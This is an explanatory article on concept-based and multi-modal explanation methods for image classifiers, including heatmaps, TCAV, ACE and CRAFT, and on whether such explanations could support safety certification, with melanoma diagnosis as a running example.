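# Concept-based and multi-modal explanations of AI systems, and what they still need for certification

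## What an explanation of an AI decision is, and why certifiers take an interest

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that develops ways to show why a model produced a particular output. The field exists mainly because of neural networks. A network computes its output through a very large number of calculations, and an automatic training procedure adjusts their settings to fit examples. A person who reads these settings learns almost nothing about why one photograph came out as "cancer" and another as "harmless". The most common explanation methods, called feature attribution, score each part of the input for its contribution to the output. For images, researchers draw these scores as a heatmap. Concept-based explanations use properties that people have words for, such as "striped". Multi-modal explanations either combine several forms, such as a sentence with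 a marked image region, or show how a model combined several kinds of input.

Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body, based on documented evidence, that a product meets stated requirements. Neural networks are hard to certify this way, and explanations of their decisions may help. Experts interviewed for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) named both concept-based and multi-modal explanations as promising.

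### One decision and its heatmap

Suppose a dermatologist photographs a mole and a classifier labels it melanoma. When the dermatologist asks why, the software returns the photograph with the lower left of the mole coloured red.

Producing that red patch takes a few steps. The photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called its activations, from the layer before it. The last layer yields one score per class. A gradient measures how much a score changes relative to a small change in one number earlier in the chain, either a pixel or an activation. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) writes the gradient for a single pixel as $\partial h_k(x) / \partial x_{a,b}$, where $h_k(x)$ is the score for class $k$ on image $x$ and $x_{a,b}$ is the pixel at position $(a,b)$. If raising the pixel by 0.01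 raises the melanoma score by 0.002, the gradient is 0.2.

Grad-CAM, a common method in skin-cancer research, works further along in the network, on the activations of the last convolutional layer, which still keep the rough layout of the photograph. It weights these activations by the gradients of the class score and adds them into one coarse map. Other methods do not use gradients. RISE, for example, covers parts of the image and records the score each time. *CE-FAM* (2025), which proposes a concept-based alternative, surveys these families of methods and finds that they all leave the user to work out what the marked pixels mean.

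This limit is a practical problem for the dermatologist. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes what the doctor does next. The doctor looks at the lower left of the mole, finds what is likely to be a good reason for suspicion, and assumes that the classifier used it. The map doesn't support that assumption, because the red covers the patch's colour, outline and texture all at once. It may also cover a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark, which often appear in photographs of suspicious moles and which a network can learn to associate with cancer.

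Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows that knowing which parts of an image a model focuses on can tell us little about why it chose a class. In one example, heatmaps of the same dog photograph for the classes "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. According to Rudin, such maps tend to highlight edges regardless of the class. Readers seldom notice because researchers usually print only the map for the correct class.

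Kim and colleagues set up a case in which they knew roughly which of two concepts mattered more to a network, then showed participants the heatmaps and asked them to pick that concept. The participants were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

It is also doubtful whether some heatmaps depend on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, and separately trained networks on random labels. A map that explains the model ought to change in both cases. For several methods it barely did, and Adebayo and colleagues compared the results to edge detection, which needs neither a model nor training data. Only two of the methods fully passed, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency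 Maps* that the choice of test tasks may have caused some of these failures. For instance, if the picture is a single white digit on black, almost any map will trace the digit. Their reply weakens the case against particular methods, but it does not help the dermatologist much, because even a map that tracked the model perfectly would show only a location.

Newer papers still criticise pixel-level explanations. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the difficulty of linking important pixels to meaningful concepts. It promotes a rival method, so its criticism calls for some caution. But *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review of the field, also warns that pixel-level maps are often noisy and can change substantially after small changes to the image. It adds that Grad-CAM may mark broad regions where a doctor needs precise structures.

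### Kinds of explanation, and when one is true

The heatmap in the example is a post-hoc explanation because the classifier was trained without regard to explaining it, and a separate method computed the heatmap afterwards. A built-in explanation comes from a model whose own structure people can follow, such as a short list of rules. A neural network can also be forced to compute its output through a layer of named concepts. Post-hoc methods are far more common. In a 2022 review that Chanda and colleagues cite, 27 of 29 studies on explaining skin-image classifiers used them.

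An explanation is local when it covers one output and global when it covers a whole class or model. For example, "stripes raised the zebra score for this photograph" is a local explanation, while "stripes raise the zebra score for most photographs of zebras" is a global one. A doctor considering one patient needs a local explanation. A global explanation is more useful for checking a classifier before release, because without one someone must look through heatmaps one at a time and guess at the pattern.

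For certification, the most important distinction is between faithful and plausible explanations. A faithful explanation reports what produced the output, while a plausible one convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts from age and criminal record whether a person will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in American data, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race. That rule would be an unfaithful explanation because the first model does not use race as an input.

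Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, so every post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, and high-stakes decisions should use only built-in explanations. This argument applies most strongly to explanations that are themselves stand-in models. A narrower statement, such as "this score rises when the stripes get stronger", covers only part of the computation and may still be true of that part. Kim and colleagues point out that switching to built-in explanations would require owners to replace models that already work well. Chanda and colleagues add that built-in methods need training data with human-understandable concepts and often lose some accuracy. Rudin disputes the loss of accuracy and reports never having encountered a high-stakes application that needed a black box.

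### What concept-based explanations aim to express

In this literature, a concept can be almost anything with a name. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) quotes a definition that includes colours, objects and even ideas. Some concept-based explanations show how much a concept matters to a class, such as stripes to "zebra". Others link a concept to a particular unit inside the network, or show which part of an image the network associates with the concept. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) describes concepts as a common alphabet between the user and the model.

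For the mole, the aim would be a statement such as "melanoma, because of black dots at the edge and a grey pattern". Unlike the heatmap, this names the property as well as the place. It is also a much stronger claim than a red patch, and there are more ways for it to be false. The dots may be absent, or they may be present while the network relied on something else. Most of the methods look for concepts in the activations, for instance as a direction that separates striped images from others (a concept activation vector). Whether such a direction really corresponds to the word must be tested.

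Precision and recall measure how well a detector finds a concept. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. Suppose 100 photographs in a collection show black dots at the edge of a mole. If a detector flags 50 photographs and 40 of those show the dots, its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. A doctor could mostly believe this detector when it reports dots, but should conclude very little when it reports none. Neither figure measures whether the classifier used the dots in its diagnosis.

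### Two senses of "multi-modal"

A modality is a kind of data or a form of presentation, such as image, text, sound or a series of measurements. The term "multi-modal explanation" has two meanings, which are easy to confuse because both often involve an image and some text.

In the first sense, the explanation itself takes several forms. The system of Chanda and colleagues takes only a skin image as input and produces a diagnosis, a text listing the characteristics it detected, and outlines on the image around the regions where it detected them. This explanation is also concept-based, so the two categories overlap.

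In the second sense, the model takes several kinds of data, and the explanation should show how it combined them. *Visual and lesion descriptor fusion using cross-attention for skin disease diagnosis* presents a model that receives a photograph and a written description of symptoms. Its explanation is a Grad-CAM heatmap over the photograph. Such a heatmap cannot show how much the description affected the diagnosis, or whether the model would have given the same answer without the photograph. In 2024, Lee and colleagues wrote that concept-based work on models with several inputs had only just started and mostly dealt with pairs of images and text.

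### How an ordinary product gets its certificate

An example from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, illustrates the usual procedure. A lathe has front and rear safety doors that do not lock, so a worker can open one while the spindle is turning.

The manufacturer begins with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the machine could hurt someone. For the lathe, the dangers are the rotating spindle and the moving tool. The manufacturer then needs two types of requirements. IEC (2022), the international standards body for electrical equipment, derives the first type from the hazard analysis. These requirements specify what must happen to prevent injury. On the lathe, opening a door must stop the dangerous movements, and DGUV's *Safety functions to EN ISO 13849-1 where multiple overlapping hazards are present* (2010) adds that motors must not start unexpectedly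 while a door is open. The second type comes from the risk assessment and sets how reliably the function must work, measured for machine controls as the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004) explains that a system is safety-related when it has to perform such functions to keep risk at an accepted level.

The manufacturer then collects circuit diagrams, failure calculations, test records and other evidence that the lathe meets both requirements. Finally, an independent body compares the evidence with the standard.

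Other industries use variations of this scheme. In aviation, engineers grade the loss of each function from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic", and the grade determines how strict the development process must be (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*). Railways require a report from an independent safety assessor. The rules for cars are looser. A new vehicle model must conform to national and international norms, but individual equipment is not certified, and manufacturers adopt the main functional safety standard voluntarily.

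### Why a trained network fits badly

The lathe's assessor relies on two assumptions that usually go unstated, but which a certification expert named in Fresz and colleagues' interviews. The "competent programmer hypothesis" is that a capable person wrote the software, so its errors will not be wholly unpredictable. The "uniformity hypothesis" is that the result of a test on one input also holds for similar inputs. If the spindle stops when a tester opens the door at 1,000 revolutions per minute, it will very probably stop at 1,010, because the same few lines of control code handle both speeds.

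A trained network breaks the first assumption because nobody wrote its rules. Engineers choose the training algorithm and the data, and training produces the rules. Often nobody could have written them. Delseny and colleagues give pedestrian detection as an example of a function that people cannot fully define. That is why engineers want to use machine learning for it, but it also means that the requirements are incomplete before testing begins.

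The second assumption fails because a small change to an image can change the label. Delseny and colleagues describe the desired property, local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input $x$ if it assigns the same label to every $x'$ with $\lVert x - x' \rVert < \delta$, that is, to every input closer to $x$ than some small distance $\delta$. Even a proof of local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of one tested image. The analyst also has to choose how to measure distance, and two photographs of the same mole from slightly different angles can be far apart when compared pixel by pixel.

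An explanation looks attractive because it might stand in for the missing rules, provided it is faithful. If an assessor knew that a classifier relied on irregular borders and ignored rulers, the assessor could treat "photographs with irregular borders" as a group for testing, much like a range of spindle speeds.

### Three uses of an explanation

Developers use explanations to find faults. If a heatmap highlights the ruler in many photographs, a developer may suspect that the classifier relies on it, and can check by cropping the ruler out and running the classifier again. An explanation method can be wrong quite often and still be useful for this purpose, because the developer confirms each finding by other means and false alarms only waste time.

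Operators use explanations to decide whether to accept a particular output. The explanation has to be right about that case, and the operator has to understand it in the time available, which may be minutes for a dermatologist and a second or two for a driver. There is some evidence that explanations help. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) showed 76 dermatologists AI diagnoses, first without explanations and then with explanations that combined text and marked regions. The dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles they classified correctly, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The group's 2024 study of 116 clinicians found no significant gain in accuracy, although the clinicians' trust in the system rose.

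Authorities would use explanations as evidence that no unacceptable faults remain in a system. This is a much harder standard to meet than a developer's need to find some faults, because a method that misses faults cannot provide such evidence. Delseny and colleagues wrote in 2021 that methods for proving an explanation correct were still lacking. Fresz and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2024 between using explanations for debugging, which their interviewees had done successfully, and using them for assurance, which would require guarantees about the explanations themselves or at least estimates of how far to trust them.

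Success in one use therefore does not guarantee success in another. The open questions are which of the three uses can be supported now by concept-based and multi-modal explanations, and what research would have to deliver before these explanations could support the others.

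## Testing a trained network for a chosen concept

A developer who suspects that a melanoma classifier relies on rulers can test the trained network for that concept without retraining it. The best-known method is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2017. The developer picks a concept and a class, and TCAV gives a number between 0 and 1 for how consistently the concept pushes the network towards that class. The concept does not have to be among the network's classes or training labels, but someone has to think of it first. Other methods can search a network for concepts without labels.

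### From example images to a score

The procedure has six steps:

1. The developer collects images that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a second set of random images.
2. The network processes both sets, and the developer records the activations at one chosen layer.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. If the layer had only two activations, each image would be a point on a plane, and the classifier would be a straight line between the two groups.
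4. The developer takes the direction at right angles to that line, pointing towards the striped images, and scales it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector (CAV), $v$.
5. For every image $x$ of the class, the developer computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations, and takes its dot product with $v$. The result is the sensitivity $S(x)$.
6. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S(x)$ is above 0.

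Let $f_l(x)$ be the activations at layer $l$, and let $h_{l,k}$ be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the score for class $k$. Then

$$S(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \varepsilon v) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\varepsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v .$$

So a sensitivity of 0.3 means that a very small step $\varepsilon$ along $v$ raises the class score by about $0.3\varepsilon$.

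Take a layer with two activations, a "striped" vector $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and four photographs of zebras:

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Dot product with $v$ | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | (−0.2, 0.5) | −0.12 + 0.4 | 0.28 |
| 3 | (0.5, −1) | 0.3 − 0.8 | −0.5 |
| 4 | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.48 + 0.08 | 0.56 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

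This means that in three of the four photographs, pushing the activations slightly in the "striped" direction would raise the zebra score. It does not mean that stripes account for 75% of the decision, or that the network recognised three of the zebras by their stripes. The concept score also does not depend on the size of the sensitivities. If the first sensitivity were 0.002 instead of 0.2, the score would still be 0.75, so two concepts with equal scores can differ a hundredfold in strength. With a score of 0.5, the concept may hardly matter, or it may strongly raise the zebra score in half the photographs and strongly lower it in the other half.

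### Ruling out a meaningless vector

Any two sets of images produce a vector, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with the same concept images and new random images each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain.

A later version of the test measures the baseline score instead of assuming it is 0.5. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) train 30 vectors per concept and compare their scores with those of vectors that separate one random set from another, which are usually close to 0.5. They accept a concept if the two average scores differ at a significance level of 0.01.

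The test is fairly easy to pass. Suppose the scores from 500 runs average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error is then about 0.0045, so the difference from 0.5 is highly significant, although the concept pushes in the same direction in barely more than half the images. Every run uses the same concept images, so the test cannot detect a flaw in them. It can show that a direction is not arbitrary, but not that the direction represents the concept it is named after. A concept that fails the test may still matter to the network, so a failed test does not show that a classifier ignores a concept such as rulers.

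### The first demonstrations

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two image classifiers then in wide use. Many results matched common sense, such as red mattering for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Others were less welcome, because the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" and the class "ping-pong ball" was sensitive to race, though nobody had trained the networks on gender or race categories. For dumbbells, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to identify "arms" as the most important concept tested. This agreed with earlier work showing that a network's representation of a dumbbell included the arm holding it.

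Agreement with expectations is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, since a plausible but wrong explanation would also agree with them. In a more useful experiment, researchers could check TCAV's answer separately. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed at the bottom. In one training set the word always matched the picture, and in the others random words replaced some of the captions. Each network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, the researchers removed the captions and measured accuracy again. For cabs, accuracy stayed high in all four networks, and TCAV correctly scored the picture above the caption. For cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions were more accurate than the others once the captions were removed, and their TCAV scores for the picture were also higher. This is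 good evidence that TCAV can work, but the test was easy because a printed word and a photographed cab are very different concepts.

The medical demonstration concerned diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors grade from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). At level 4, the concepts that doctors use for diagnosis had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. At level 1, the network was also sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2. This was a specific fault for a developer to investigate, and the network often mistook level 1 for level 2, which was an independent sign that the fault was real. The doctor who reviewed the results wanted the network to give those aneurysms less weight.

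### Different random images, different scores

Research since then has mostly studied how easily the score changes for an unchanged network. One cause is the random images. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that a developer may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next for the same network and concept.

Using more random images makes the vector more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau prove, under mild assumptions, that if the concept images stay fixed, the vector's variance falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. Their experiments on images, tables, text and image-text models showed the same pattern. The variance of the sensitivities falls in the same way, but in most of the experiments the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant.

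The problem arises because the score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. If a new draw of random images turns the "striped" vector by 13 degrees, from (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.4, 0.92), the sensitivity of the first zebra photograph falls from 0.2 to −0.06. The other three sensitivities keep their signs, but this one change lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.5. Wenkmann and Garreau call photographs whose sensitivity is at or near zero "borderline points".

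Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, give a simple model of such a photograph. Its measured sensitivity follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$, the true value, and variance $\sigma^2/N$. The probability of a positive sign is then

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and the variance of the vote is $p(1-p)$. If $\mu = 0$, then $p$ is 0.5 for every $N$, and the vote remains a coin flip however many images the developer adds. If $\mu$ is one hundredth of $\sigma$, the vote does settle eventually, but slowly: $p$ is 0.54 with 100 random images and still only 0.84 with 10,000. Wenkmann and Garreau used between 10 and 300 random images per vector. In that range a nearly neutral photograph looks the same as an exactly neutral one, so their plateau need not be permanent.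 For a developer with a few hundred images the difference hardly matters.

For a stable vector, which a developer might need to correct a bias inside the network, they recommend using as many random images as possible in a single run. They also recommend replacing the linear classifier with the average activation of the concept images minus that of the random images. Earlier work found this calculation to be about 46 times faster than the usual logistic regression. For a stable score, they recommend splitting the random images over several runs and averaging the results, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

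Schnoor and colleagues dispute the splitting. With a fixed supply of images, more runs mean fewer images per run, so each vector is noisier and the average score drifts towards 0.5. They would rather train one vector on everything and replace the yes-or-no vote with a gradual one:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\frac{S(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right).$$

Here $m$ is the number of images in the class and $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of image $i$'s sensitivity across draws of the example images. A sensitivity far above zero counts as almost 1, and one close to zero counts as about one half. If $\tau_i$ is 0.2 for all four zebras, the score falls from 0.69 with the original vector to 0.58 with the turned one, which is less than half the drop from 0.75 to 0.5.

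Schnoor and colleagues also prove that, if the noise is normal and its size is known, a flatter version of this curve gives the same expected result as averaging over several runs, with no more variance. In practice the developer has to estimate the size of the noise. Tests on a dataset of bird photographs supported the prediction, and the ranking of concepts hardly changed. The gradual vote therefore makes results more repeatable, but it would not correct a vector that points the wrong way.

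### Different layers, different scores

The developer also has to choose a layer, and the choice can reverse the test's result. Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a dataset of artificial images in which they controlled the colour, shape and texture of every object. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next. The vectors were not obviously inaccurate, since the linear classifiers recognised shapes with more than 93% accuracy at each layer tested.

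Nicolson and colleagues also prove that vectors at two layers can have identical effects on every input only if the calculation between the layers is a linear function plus a function that repeats each time the first vector is added. Ordinary networks are unlikely to meet this condition. They commonly use the rectified linear unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the output by 1, while adding 1 to an activation of −3 changes nothing, so no single vector added at the later layer can reproduce both effects.

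The layers of a network mostly agree. Nicolson and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 means that all layers point the same way and 0 means that they split evenly. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. But 14% of the ImageNet combinations of concept and class scored 0.5 or lower, so at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. A developer who tests only one layer cannot tell whether the result comes from one of these combinations.

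Nicolson and colleagues therefore recommend creating vectors for several layers instead of one. They also exclude any layer followed only by linear steps. The gradient at such a layer is the same for every image, so every image gives the same result and a single vector can only score 0 or 1. The layer's position alone makes these scores extreme, so they are not decisive evidence about the concept.

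He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, try to remove the disagreement between layers. They compress the vectors from all layers to a common size, train a model to bring vectors for the same concept closer together, and fuse them into one "global" vector. They then translate this vector back to each layer and compute scores as usual. On GoogLeNet, the standard deviation across layers of the score for "dotted" in the class "zebra" fell from 0.218 to 0.019. For "striped", it fell from 0.185 to 0.042, and the average score fell from 0.78 to 0.70.

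These reductions are weak evidence that the new scores are more faithful, because the training procedure penalises differences in scores between layers. He and colleagues also show maps in which the fused "striped" vector picks out the zebra's body more precisely than the original vectors did. This is more encouraging, but the maps are a few selected illustrations. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that different layers represent different aspects of a concept. If they are right, some of the disagreement between layers is information about the network, and fusing the vectors would hide it.

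### Vectors that mean more than their label

A vector named "red" may also point towards other things that tend to be red. Nicolson and colleagues produced this effect deliberately using two versions of Elements. In the first, colour and shape were independent. In the second, triangles could be any colour, but only triangles could be red. They tested the class "striped triangles", for which colour is irrelevant. In the first version, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In the second, "red" had a high score too.

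They conclude that the network probably did not use red, because it classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a network could add a little to its score for red objects and still get every image right. Either way, the TCAV score alone could not separate sensitivity to red from sensitivity to triangles.

Developers can look for such overlaps by computing the cosine similarity between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If "red" and "triangle" have a high similarity, a high score for one may be due to the other. The comparison also showed negative similarities between colours, so the "red" vector partly meant "not blue" and "not green". A vector can also depend on location. If the striped examples all have their stripes on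 the left, the vector can come to mean "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues detect this by plotting how much each region of the image contributes to the vector.

The choice of example images, known as the probe dataset, can change a concept's vector almost completely. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained vectors for 32 concepts in a scene-classification network, once on each of two public image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. Most vectors separated images with the concept from images without it. Yet the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was below 0.1, and for "rock" it was slightly negative. Similarities this close to 0 are also typical of unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions.

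This comparison shows that the direction found for "rock" in a network depends on the image collection used to find it. It compared vectors rather than TCAV scores, so it does not show that every conclusion would change. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the directions differ because the collections have different contents. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. They advise choosing probe images that resemble the network's training data.

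They also advise using only concepts that are easy to learn. In one of their experiments, an explanation of the class "bathroom" used "toilet", "shower" and other concepts that were all harder for a model to learn than "bathroom" itself. A network seems unlikely to recognise bathrooms by first recognising things that are harder to learn.

### The melanoma classifier revisited

All of these problems appeared when Nicolson and colleagues tested a melanoma classifier they had trained on a public collection of skin images. They used twelve clinical concepts from an expert-labelled dataset and three possible distractions, including rulers, with 70 images for each concept.

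The linear classifiers for the clinical concepts were right only 50 to 65% of the time when random skin images were the contrast, where guessing gives 50%. When the researchers instead used images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75%, and the TCAV scores looked convincing. Irregular and atypical features had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many of the results agreed across layers.

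But the vectors had changed their meaning. The vector for "regular vascular structures" was now most similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures", its medical opposite, probably because both separated lesions with visible vessels from lesions without them. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could produce meaningful scores. A developer who had checked only the significance test and the agreement with medical knowledge would have accepted the second set.

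Rulers are visually simple, and their vectors were much more accurate. Even so, rulers appeared to make a melanoma diagnosis more likely at one layer and less likely at another. The two vectors' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point, which gave no reason to prefer either.

### Concept images and groups of people

The same mechanism can make a vector fit some groups of people better than others. When Kim and colleagues trained a vector on photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest, probably because so many of the executives wore suits. The vector had captured a feature that the examples shared but that was not part of the label. If a hospital collects examples of "irregular border" mainly from patients with light skin, the resulting vector may partly point towards light skin, and its scores may be less reliable for patients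 with darker skin.

There is little direct evidence on this point. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, list TCAV among the methods open to "conceptual bias" and cite a finding that explanations are systematically worse for demographic minorities. But they class that finding under feature attribution, so it supports the concern about concept vectors only indirectly.

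The bird experiments by Schnoor and colleagues suggest a remedy. Some features are common in certain species and rare in others, so a vector meant to represent a feature can partly represent the species. The researchers therefore compared birds with and without the feature within each species, then averaged the differences, giving each species equal weight. The resulting scores sometimes differed considerably from those based on all birds together. A hospital could make the same comparison within each skin tone if it had enough labelled images of each.

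### Encoded is not the same as used

Encoding a concept is easy to confuse with using it. A network encodes a concept if its activations contain enough information to recognise the concept, and uses it if that information affects the output. Schnoor and colleagues use the accuracy of the linear classifier to assess encoding and the sensitivities to assess use.

High accuracy from a linear classifier is fairly good evidence that a network encodes a concept, but it does not establish that the network uses the concept to predict a particular class. In the ImageNet network that Nicolson and colleagues examined, linear classifiers recognised stripes with more than 96% accuracy at every layer tested, yet at most of those layers TCAV detected no sensitivity to stripes for tigers or leopards.

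A sensitivity describes what would happen if someone moved the activations slightly along $v$, which may differ from how the network responds to the concept itself. Real photographs with more stripes may not move the activations in that direction, and the direction may also represent triangles or suits along with the named concept. Schnoor and colleagues caution that agreement with a reference vector does not show that the vector captures a causal change in the concept.

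A more direct test changes the concept in the input and runs the network again. Kim and colleagues did this by removing the captions from their photographs, and that check made their TCAV scores believable. A developer can test for the influence of a ruler in the same way, by cropping it out of the image. An irregular border is much harder to test, because smoothing it also changes the mole's area and some of its colour, and any of these changes could alter the diagnosis.

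## Finding and naming concepts that a network learned by itself

TCAV can test whether a network relies on a concept such as basketball jerseys, but a developer has to think of the concept first. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that finds concepts by collecting recurring pieces of photographs. For the class "basketball", the players' jerseys were more important to the network's predictions than the ball. The researchers then inspected 50 of the training images and saw a jersey in 48.

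In concept discovery methods, an algorithm first looks for recurring patterns in the activations, and a person or a second model then names them. This reverses the order used in TCAV, so nobody has to guess the concepts in advance. However, the algorithm can return patterns that the network doesn't use or that no word fits.

### Grouping pieces of images

Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), the method behind the basketball result, needs a trained classifier and images of one class. Fifty images per class were enough in the experiments. ACE cuts each image at three resolutions, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. It resizes every piece to fit the network's input and records the activations at a late layer. It then groups pieces with similar activations and discards those far from the centre of their group. Finally, ACE uses each remaining group as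 a set of concept images for TCAV and outputs a list of the groups with their scores.

People find the groups coherent. When Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people six images and asked which one did not belong, the participants were right 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. They agreed less on what to call the groups. When asked to describe a group in one word, 56% of participants on average chose the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". The difference would matter to an assessor because a classifier that relies on faces will fail on different photographs from one that relies on whole people.

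The groups also affect the network's output. Removing the five most important concepts from the images made the network misclassify more than 80% of those it had classified correctly.

Discarding outliers makes the groups cleaner, but it can hide what a tester is looking for. If grass appears in only one photograph of a police van, ACE drops it as irrelevant to the class. It could also drop a surgeon's pen mark that appears in two of fifty mole photographs.

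### Splitting activations into parts

ACE also assigns each piece to a single group, although a piece of a photograph may show both fur and grass. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, avoid this by treating each piece as a mixture. They take rectangular crops of the images that the network assigned to a class, including those it got wrong, and write the crops' activations as a table $A$ with one row per crop. They then look for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

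$$A \approx UW, \qquad \min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - UW \rVert_F^2 .$$

Each row of $W$ represents a concept as a list of activations. Each row of $U$ gives how much of each concept is in one crop. The expression on the right is half the sum of the squared errors over the whole table.

Suppose a layer has three activations and the algorithm finds two concepts, $w_1 = (2, 0, 1)$ and $w_2 = (0, 3, 1)$:

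| Crop | Activations (row of $A$) | Amount of $w_1$ | Amount of $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 3, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | (4, 3, 3) | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | (2, 6, 3) | 1 | 2 |

Crop 3, for instance, is $2w_1 + w_2$. If the crops with the most $w_1$ all show fur, a person would call that concept "fur". No entry may be negative, so the algorithm can only build a crop by adding concepts. The result is easier to read than one in which a crop contains "minus two parts grass".

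Different sets of concepts can sometimes reproduce the same table exactly, so a perfect reconstruction does not prove that the algorithm has found the right parts. If the collection contained only crops 3 and 4, the algorithm could take (4, 3, 3) and (2, 6, 3) as the two concepts and reproduce the table without error. Each "concept" would then be a blend of fur and whatever $w_2$ stands for.

To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the amounts in $U$ by random numbers between 0 and 1, feeds the altered activations through the rest of the network and records how much the class score varies. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of that variance involving the concept, alone or in combination with others. If the class score were $3M_1 + M_2$, where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the random multipliers for two concepts, the indices would be 0.9 and 0.1. TCAV would give both concepts a 1, because increasing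 either one always raises the class score. When Fel and colleagues deleted concepts in order of importance, the class score fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with the TCAV ranking.

In one example, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". An ordinary heatmap did not explain the mistake. The two most influential concepts CRAFT extracted were dirt, which is common in photographs of the class "shovel", and what looked like ski trousers, which people often wear to shovel snow.

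The CRAFT paper also tested whether the explanations help people predict a network's output on new images. On a task with huskies and wolves, participants who had studied CRAFT explanations were right 95.5% of the time in the last session, compared with 84.1% for Grad-CAM and 62.9% with no explanation. On a task with fossil leaves, CRAFT was barely better than the best heatmaps. On a task with two species of fox, participants did worse with CRAFT (49.4%) than with no explanation (58.8%).

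### Why one neuron can mean several things

The simpler method of treating each neuron as a concept and looking up which images activate it often fails, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) starts from this hypothesis.

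A layer with two neurons can represent three concepts, such as wheels, fur and lettering, by using three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron changes with all three concepts and the second with two of them, so neither neuron represents a single concept. Later layers can still tell the concepts apart as long as few of them occur at once.

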